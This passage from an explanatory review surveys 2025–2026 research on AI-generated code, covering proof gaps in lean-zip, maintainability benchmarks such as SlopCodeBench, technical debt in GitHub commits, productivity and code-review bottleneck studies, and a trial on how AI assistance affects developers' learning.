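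*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on heavy testing of lean-zip, done with Claude's help. The testing found no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs, but it did find two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The proofs relied on the assumption that the runtime worked.

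A specification can also be wrong, in which case a proof that the code meets it does not show that the code is correct. If the specification requires `is_leap_year` to return true for every year divisible by four and false for all others, the faulty function satisfies it. A proof checker cannot detect the error because it compares the program with the specification, not with the calendar rules. Even expert review may not be enough, as the gaps in VeriContest's specifications showed.

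Writing a formal specification can at least force people to state their assumptions. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, had Claude prove the theorems from one of its papers. The work revealed that one method gave a slightly weaker guarantee of secrecy than the company had claimed. Claude could write the proofs with little human help, because the checker rejects any that are wrong. The company found it harder to write the definitions and statements that the proofs rely on, which people had to check carefully against their intended meaning.

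Proofs that are easy to produce will therefore help most where people already agree on what a program must do. Crashes are almost always unwanted, and zlib has had a public standard since 1996. A company that orders a new billing system has no such standard, so it would have to decide what the system should do before anyone could prove that the system does it.

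## Is generated code harder to change later?

Two versions of a program can pass the same tests even though one is harder to change later. Suppose the shop with the mailing list decides that "ann+sales@shop.org" and "ann@shop.org" should count as the same address. If a single function checks whether two addresses match, the change takes a line or two. If five parts of the program each contain their own copy of the rule, somebody has to find all five, and the program will treat Ann as two customers wherever they miss one.

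Maintainability is how easily people or agents can later understand, correct and extend code. Some researchers measure it by having a person or an agent make a change and recording the time, cost or success. Others calculate figures from the code itself, such as the share of duplicated lines. These figures are much easier to collect, but they are only proxies for the effort a real change takes.

### When people extend code written with AI help

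*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, and about half of them used AI tools. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended its search function without AI. The table shows the second-phase results.

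| | Program written with AI | Program written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who extended it | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, Borg's employer. Code loses points for more than 25 warning signs, such as duplicated code and deeply nested conditions. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant.

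The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 participants in the second phase but had 75. That gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 57 percent chance of detecting one of 0.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code, so the results are compatible with such code taking about a fifth longer to extend. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

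The programs did differ in style. People who extended an AI-assisted program made an already complicated function worse in 55 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent in the other group, mostly by adding one more branch to the search function. People who extended the other programs more often passed long lists of simple values between functions. CodeHealth also doesn't measure the amount of code. One participant's program received the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase even though AI tools had added 10,788 lines to it, mainly comments, tests and a styling library. Nobody working without AI added more than 660 lines in that phase.

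In the first phase, the median time was 30.7 percent shorter with AI, although the participants who used AI already preferred to work that way. Working faster apparently did not create much extra work for the next developer. But the experiment ran between October 2024 and January 2025, and most AI users worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person chose what to accept, so the result is weak evidence about code that today's agents write on their own.

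### When agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) tested agents working without human guidance. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new requirement and the code it has written so far, but no tests and no record of its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, and later stages add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific code throughout the program early on will have a lot to rewrite. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design itself, and it does so without knowing what will come next.

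No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of the stages. This standard is harsh because each stage repeats the tests from all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the stages when only the new tests are counted, and 66.8 percent when only the tests for the main features are counted.

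Newer models have barely improved on this. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict solve rate on *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. It solved 32 stages (16.3 percent), three more than GPT-5.5.

### Measuring erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed from stage to stage. They started from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. In simple code, it equals one plus the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. The `remove_duplicates` function for the mailing list has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3.

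Each function then gets a mass that also depends on its length:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The nine lines of `remove_duplicates` give it a mass of 3 × 3 = 9. *Erosion* is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
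| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only function A is above the cutoff, so erosion is 120/152, or about 0.79. The cutoff means that a small change in the code can cause a large jump in erosion. If function A had a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero, and one more `if` would raise it to 110/142, or about 0.77. Erosion is therefore more informative as an average over many programs than as a measure of a single program.

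*Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match a known pattern of wasteful code. One pattern on Snorkel AI's list is `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`.

Erosion increased in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool in eight stages. The tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard component for reading a command's options. By the last stage, the agent had replaced it with a handwritten loop. Each of seven options had its own nearly identical pair of branches in that loop, though a short helper function could have handled all seven.

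For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. The next table also includes some newer models from the leaderboard, each at the highest effort setting listed.

| | Strict solve rate (percent) | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | – | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents in the original study, average | – | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
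| GPT-5.5, asked for good style | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 13.3 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

If the scoring has stayed the same, some newer models write less verbose code than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the human average. Others have not improved, and GPT-6 Sol's code is still about twice as verbose as the human projects. Erosion has not clearly improved since GPT-5.5.

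The comparison with human projects has some weaknesses. Many of those projects are large and mature, while the agents wrote small new programs, in which one long function makes up a bigger share of the total. Popularity does not explain the gap, because hobby projects had about the same erosion as famous ones. Erosion also rose in 53 percent of the human projects with enough history to measure. It grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but an agent's step was a whole new requirement, while a human project's step was the gap between two sampled versions. A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems.

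### Does it help to ask for good code?

Orlanski and colleagues told the agents in the main experiment only to solve the problem. They then gave three GPT models extra instructions to avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. Erosion fell by 34 to 58 percent, depending on the model, and verbosity by 28 to 36 percent. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 wrote code with less erosion than the average human project.

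These models can evidently produce better structure than they do by default. This fits the claim that models do better when somebody supplies part of the design, although here the help was only a list of general rules. But with the instructions, GPT-5.5 passed 18 stages under the strict standard instead of 29, and GPT-5.4 passed 18 instead of 21, while GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at 22. With so few successes, some of the drop could be chance.

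The instructions also did not stop the decay. The code started out cleaner but usually got worse at a similar rate, except with GPT-5.4. In *agent copy pasta*, an article about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski complains that agents do not refactor when they should. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. A developer who sees the third copy of a rule might move it into one function before adding anything new, but the agents mostly kept adding code.

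### Ten applications built with Cursor

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agents structure a larger program when a person guides them. The researchers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to generate ten web, mobile and utility applications. They wrote detailed descriptions and had the agent build each application feature by feature, with a person involved throughout. The applications averaged 16,965 lines in 114 files. When the researchers tested the features by hand, the applications scored an average of 91 percent for working correctly.

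The researchers then searched the code for design faults with two commercial tools. CodeScene found 1,305. SonarQube, which checks code against a long list of rules, found 3,193 after the researchers removed 1,612 false alarms by hand. The most common faults included duplicated code, overly long or complicated functions, poor error handling, and code that did not follow the recommended practices of its framework. Many of the faults broke well-known design principles, such as giving each part of a program a single responsibility.

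The study has no human-written applications to compare with these totals. SonarQube's total comes to about 19 faults per thousand lines. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) lists SonarQube results for three established open-source projects, which had about 11, 27 and 49 faults per thousand lines. The figures are only roughly comparable, since the programs use different languages and the open-source totals still include false alarms, but they give no reason to think that the Cursor applications were unusually bad. The two tools also agreed on only 133 faults, so the number of design faults found in a program depends heavily on the tool used.

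### Why the studies disagree

*Echoes of AI* found no sign of harm, while *SlopCodeBench* found decay in three-quarters of the runs. Both can be right because they studied different ways of working. The developers in *Echoes of AI* read the generated code and decided what to keep, so they supplied much of the judgement about design. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* had no one to reject duplicated branches in their code.

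The number of changes matters too. Participants in *Echoes of AI* extended a program only once, and one extra branch in a search function causes little trouble. The agents changed each program over three to eight rounds, and each round built on the shortcuts from the one before. If Borg and colleagues had asked eight developers to change each program in turn, they might have found a difference, with or without AI.

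They also measured how long a developer needed to make a change, which matters in itself. Erosion, verbosity and fault counts matter only if they make changes slower, more expensive or more likely to fail. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, erosion was almost uncorrelated with whether the agent passed the next stage (−0.02) and weakly correlated with the cost of that stage (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Changing the complexity cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference. A program with high erosion is probably unpleasant to read, but these results do not show that it was much harder for an agent to extend.

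Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which developers extend programs that agents, working alone, have already changed several times. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, considered a simpler version with a single earlier change, but it would have required recruiting too many developers.

### Do agents need well-structured code?

One reply to these worries is that structure matters less once agents maintain the code. Programmers divide code into short functions with clear names partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. An agent can read a 240-line function in one step, and it does not get tired of updating seven copies of the same rule. On this view, the few long files that agents wrote in ProgramBench are a reasonable way to organize code that no person will read.

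Patel and colleagues tested part of this question by comparing how well agents build on human code and on agent code. They took 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks. For each task, they removed the bodies of the functions it would involve and had an agent write them again. The human and agent versions both passed the project's existing tests. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once from each version.

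The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all since overtaken by newer ones. Each worked on four benchmarks, giving 16 comparisons between human and agent code. The solve rate was lower on agent code in 12 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was from 45.2 percent on human code to 32.0 percent on agent code. In 454 cases the model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64 percent of those it succeeded on the human version.

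But poor structure does not seem to be the reason, because differences in complexity and length between the two versions did not predict which one the model would succeed on. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, a human-written function might stop with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version returns nothing. If no test covers a missing setting, both versions pass. A later feature that relies on the error will then work with the human version and fail with the agent's. This is the familiar problem of incomplete tests, which tidier code would not fix. It explains only part of the gap, because an AI judge traced a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

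The human versions also had an advantage. Developers wrote the original tasks and tests for projects that contained the human code, so otherwise harmless differences in the agent's version could only hurt its results. The models may also have seen the human code in training.

Trivedi and Schmitt isolated the effect of structure more directly. They work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and so has an interest in the answer. They prepared two versions of each of six projects. The two versions behaved the same, but one broke more SonarQube rules. Agents created these pairs by cleaning up ordinary code in three projects and making clean code messier in the other three, for example by merging short functions into long ones and copying logic. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

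The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3 percent) as on the messier code (92.1 percent), but it needed less effort on the cleaner code. It read 7 percent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 percent fewer, and went back 34 percent less often to files it had already edited. The reduction in tokens read was largest, at 11 percent, for tasks that involved several parts of a program.

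The agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 of the 27 main tasks and more in the other 11. In one project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it read 35 percent fewer tokens on a task there. In another project, the cleanup added helpers around a complicated function without simplifying the function itself, so the agent had more to read and used 8 percent more tokens. Breaking up code seems to help an agent when the pieces make the right place easier to find, which is also why it helps people.

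*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) similarly found that, in 465 agent-written pull requests, the code's CodeHealth score was associated with how many tokens other agents used to review and fix it. The paper also cites earlier work in which AI tools broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code when they refactored it.

For agents, the known penalty for messy code is mostly a modest extra cost. In *SlopCodeBench*, telling agents to write better code or to plan first raised the cost of each stage by 12 percent on average. That figure includes any savings from working on cleaner code in later stages, so the savings did not cover the extra cost within three to eight rounds of changes. They might over several years, but no experiment has run that long. For now, the best reason to keep generated code well structured is that people still have to read it to review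 a change, find the cause of a failure or decide what the program should do next.

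## What happens to codebases and software output as generated code accumulates?

The experiments on maintainability followed programs through eight rounds of changes at most. Real codebases go through thousands, and by 2026 public projects on GitHub contained several years of code that people had written with AI. Researchers can use this history to study what happened to that code, but they first have to work out which code came from a model, because much of it isn't labeled. They also need a fair comparison, because a project that uses a lot of AI may be newer or more rushed than others, and either difference could affect its code.

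### How many problems stay in the code?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, in 6,299 GitHub projects. The researchers included only commits whose records name one of five AI tools, for example as a co-author. They ran automatic code checkers on the files just before and just after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if the problem was new and on a line the commit changed.

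About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one problem. The rate ranged from 7.5 percent for GitHub Copilot to 14.8 percent for Gemini, though people may use the tools for different kinds of work. The faulty commits introduced 484,366 problems, an average of 17.5 each. Of these, 89 percent were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. The rest were mistakes that can make a program fail and insecure patterns. In one project, the agent Devin wrote a function that referred to a nonexistent variable, `cache`, and would crash when it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

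The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7 percent of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8 percent for problems older than nine months and 21.3 percent for those younger than three months. Fewer of the older problems would remain if developers kept removing them at a steady rate, which suggests that developers fix most problems early or not at all. However, the oldest problems also came from older tools. The survival rate may be slightly too low, because a problem counts as gone if somebody deleted the whole file.

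The study does not compare AI-generated code with human-written code, so it cannot show that AI causes more technical debt than people do. The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 in February 2026, but the number of AI commits had also grown quickly, so the total would have risen even if every tool wrote cleaner code than a person.

### Is it good news when nobody changes a file?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated code with human-written code in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and removed irrelevant matches with fixed rules and a language model, which left 19,816 files. For each one, they looked for two human-written files of similar length in the same project and language.

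| | AI-generated files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that duplicate other code | 18.7 percent | 25.9 percent |
| Statements per function | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Errors found by a checker, per thousand lines | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| High-severity security warnings, per thousand lines | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Files changed again within 90 days | 2.0 percent | 0.3 percent |

Developers therefore returned to the AI-generated files more often, though they left nearly all files of both kinds unchanged. A smaller study, presented at a software engineering conference in June 2026, covered just over 1,000 files from 100 popular projects and identified the AI-generated ones from pull requests that agents had opened. It found instead that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. Changes to the AI-generated files mostly added features, whereas changes to human-written files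 were more often bug fixes. People rather than agents made about 83 percent of the changes to the AI-generated files.

The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different code. Most of the labelled files in the larger study came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the smaller study covered agents' contributions to well-known projects.

The human-written files in the larger study may also be unusual. They came from commits that changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI-generated files. People often make commits this large when they copy an existing library into a project. Copied libraries contain a lot of duplicate code and seldom change, which could explain why the human-written files had more duplication and fewer later edits. Some of these files may also be unlabelled AI-generated code. Neither study can show that using AI caused the difference, because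 developers chose which files to write with it.

Even a reliable count of changes would not show whether the code is good. Suppose the shop's function for removing duplicate addresses has gone a year without edits. It may work, or the shop may have stopped using it. The programmers may also no longer understand it and have written a second function to avoid touching it, which makes the codebase worse even though the original looks stable.

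More frequent changes are just as ambiguous, since people often edit both buggy files and files in popular products. The smaller study's finding that people mainly extended AI-generated files is mildly encouraging, because people rarely add features to code they have abandoned. To tell good code from neglected code, researchers would also need to know how often each file runs and how many failures it causes.

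### More copying and less tidying

GitClear, which sells code analytics, studied the same question across whole codebases. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear and the software company GitKraken analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. AI-assisted commits now make up a quarter of the total.

Code duplication is 81 percent above its level before AI. GitClear counts code as duplicated when five or more meaningful lines in a row repeat elsewhere. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of refactoring, is down 70 percent. Changes to code untouched for a year have fallen by 74 percent since 2023. Code that hides errors instead of handling them is up 47 percent.

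GitClear benefits when managers worry about code quality, but the bigger weakness is that a trend over time does not isolate the effect of AI, because companies also changed their staff, products and programming languages during those years.

The changes are large enough to suggest other causes besides AI. Suppose AI-assisted commits account for a quarter of all changed code and the other three-quarters stayed as they were. Even if the AI-assisted quarter contained no refactoring, refactoring would have fallen by only 25 percent, not 70. For AI to explain the whole 81 percent rise in duplication, AI-assisted code would need more than four times the old duplication rate (1 + 0.81/0.25 = 4.24). AI could still account for more of the changes than this calculation allows, because AI-assisted commits may be larger than average and many may be unlabeled.

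The rise in duplication that GitClear found does not directly contradict Mao and colleagues' finding of less duplication in AI-generated files, because GitClear tracked a trend across all code while Mao and colleagues compared code within projects. Agents in *SlopCodeBench* tended to copy code when they should have reorganized it, so AI has plausibly contributed to the rise, though nobody has shown how much.

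### Do developers finish more work with AI?

The best-known early evidence on speed is a 2025 randomized trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Because of the random assignment, the trial can show that AI caused the slowdown, while none of the studies of existing code can show cause. But it tested a small group of experts with the tools of early 2025.

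METR started a second trial later that year and published preliminary results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited developers finished 4 percent faster. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown. METR also considered the estimates unreliable because some developers refused to join or held back certain tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most and underestimated the true gain.

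*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

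The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the gain probably did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Developers worked about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues used the logs of two coding tools to see when each developer started using AI. They compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with further use, to about 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models, so its total effect could be between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

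The developers chose how much to use AI, and productive people may simply use it more, so the result is good but not conclusive evidence of causation. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending. By April 2026, its bill for Claude Code was $856 per developer per month.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. This may help explain METR's first result, since the developers in that study also worked on mature projects.

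Faster work did not lead to more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but a team may never revert code that is slow, insecure or hard to extend.

### More code than software

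A merged pull request is only one step towards software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of those steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They identified AI users from Microsoft's records of Copilot use and from traces in public projects, such as files of instructions for Claude. They matched each AI user with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately.

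The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
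| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. People may adopt a tool as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two coding tools that do not use AI and found very small effects.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output. A team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as much into each one without changing the count. Some of the extra code may also come from experiments that the developers never meant to release. The gap between 180 and 30 percent therefore does not necessarily mean that finished work was held up before release.

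Evidence from companies makes it more likely that the bottleneck exists. A separate study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), covers 718 firms up to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) and other news reports described the study in October 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. This comparison can show whether AI caused the differences between them if the firms would otherwise have developed in the same way.

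After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. The number of tasks they completed and put into use rose so little that the change could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase above 12 percent. The tasks had not become bigger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often.

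Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) writes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version still supports the view that teams produce code faster than they can read it.

### How much can faster coding save?

Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours from request to release, and writing the code takes 30 of them. If AI cuts the writing time to 3 hours, the total falls to 73, and the team can deliver about 1.37 times as many features. Even if the code appeared instantly, the team could deliver only about 1.43 times as many.

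The real saving may be smaller, because faster writing can slow down other steps. Suppose review takes 20 of the remaining 70 hours. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size. The same increase here would add 4 hours and bring the total to 77.

Queues can make this much worse. If reviewers can handle ten pull requests a day and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two every day. After 20 working days, a new pull request waits four days behind 40 others, even though no review takes longer than before.

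Demirer and colleagues express the same idea in a more general form. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as the work of reviewing it. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can replace that effort. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the next stage's output only by a factor of

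(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, this becomes 1/(1 − θ), the same form as Brooks's limit on the gain from removing accidental work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code would then raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent. They chose the value of σ that best fits their results, so the model describes the bottleneck but does not prove that it exists.

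### What would have to speed up next?

Code review is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45 percent of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. But the company that He and colleagues studied clearly had a review bottleneck. Its developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50 percent. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

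| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A written comment by a human reviewer | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now had 310. The number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. In many of the pull requests without a comment, a person approved the change without writing anything, which leaves no record of how much of the code they read.

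Public projects also merge much AI-assisted code without formal review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many pull requests.

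AI review does not seem to have reduced the pressure on reviewers much so far. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who did not. Developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review, so the survey cannot show that it is useless. AI review may also be unreliable. Agents in the *BOBA* study were poor at telling correct code from faulty code, and in the LeadDev survey 47 percent of respondents said their organizations relied on agents to review code that those same agents had written.

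Even if coding and review were instant, the 100-hour example would still need 50 hours for deciding what to build, testing it and releasing it. A computer can run tests and publish a new version, but a person still has to find out what customers need and choose between conflicting requests.

Easily generated code may even make that choice harder. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that companies used to select ideas carefully before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, and he thinks review is the only filter left. He has a product to sell, but if he is right, reviewers now have to judge whether a feature should exist as well as whether its code works.

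The last limit is how much software people will use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of the apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. If they are poor, faster coding, testing and review will only produce more software that few people want.

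## Does relying on generated code weaken developers' skills?

As models write more of the code, developers spend more of their time specifying, reviewing and debugging. People have traditionally learned these skills partly by writing code, so AI tools may be taking away practice that developers need for the remaining work.

This question covers three effects, and each needs its own evidence. A developer may fail to learn something new because the model did the work. An experienced developer may lose a skill through lack of use. A developer with excellent skills may not understand a particular program because a model wrote it. Researchers can study learning by having people learn something with or without AI and then testing them without it. They would have to study skill loss by testing the same people before and after a long period of AI use. They can study understanding by asking people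 about their own code.

### A randomized trial with an unfamiliar library

The best-known study of learning is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial that recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, though more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

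All participants had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and said that a quiz would follow. Its 14 questions covered Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging, and nobody could use AI to answer them.

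The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person who coded by hand did better than about 77 percent of the people who had AI.

Anthropic's summary and later papers such as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describe this as a 17 percent reduction, but 50 is 17 percentage points below 67, or about 25 percent lower. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, so even 17 may be slightly too high.

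The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The gap probably understates the time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In a pilot with 20 people, AI saved a significant amount of time, but the people without it often got stuck on basic Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints before the main trial.

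Why did people learn less with AI? Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that they ran into fewer errors, with a median of one compared with three. Some errors were only typos, but others required people to understand Trio. One common mistake is to leave out the word `await`:

```python
trio.sleep(1)          # prepares a pause but never starts it
await trio.sleep(1)    # pauses for one second
```

With the first line, Python prints a warning and the program carries on without pausing. Someone who has to work out why the timer prints everything at once will learn what `await` does. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers did not control how many errors people ran into, so the trial does not test the explanation directly.

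### Does it matter how people use the assistant?

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six patterns.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
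| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then had AI write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |

The twelve people who used AI to understand Trio scored about as well as people without AI, or better. The other twelve averaged less than 40 percent. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

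The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so the results don't establish that AI does no harm when people ask it for explanations. Someone curious about Trio may ask more questions and would probably have done well anyway, while someone who keeps asking for fixes may already be struggling. Each group also had only two to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could change its average considerably.

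Better evidence comes from experiments that assign people different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments in various subjects. In four, learners did better on later tests when the researchers had steered them toward working with the AI rather than having it do the work, with gains of 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two, one of them in programming, found no clear improvement. How people use AI therefore probably affects what they learn, though the table may exaggerate by how much.

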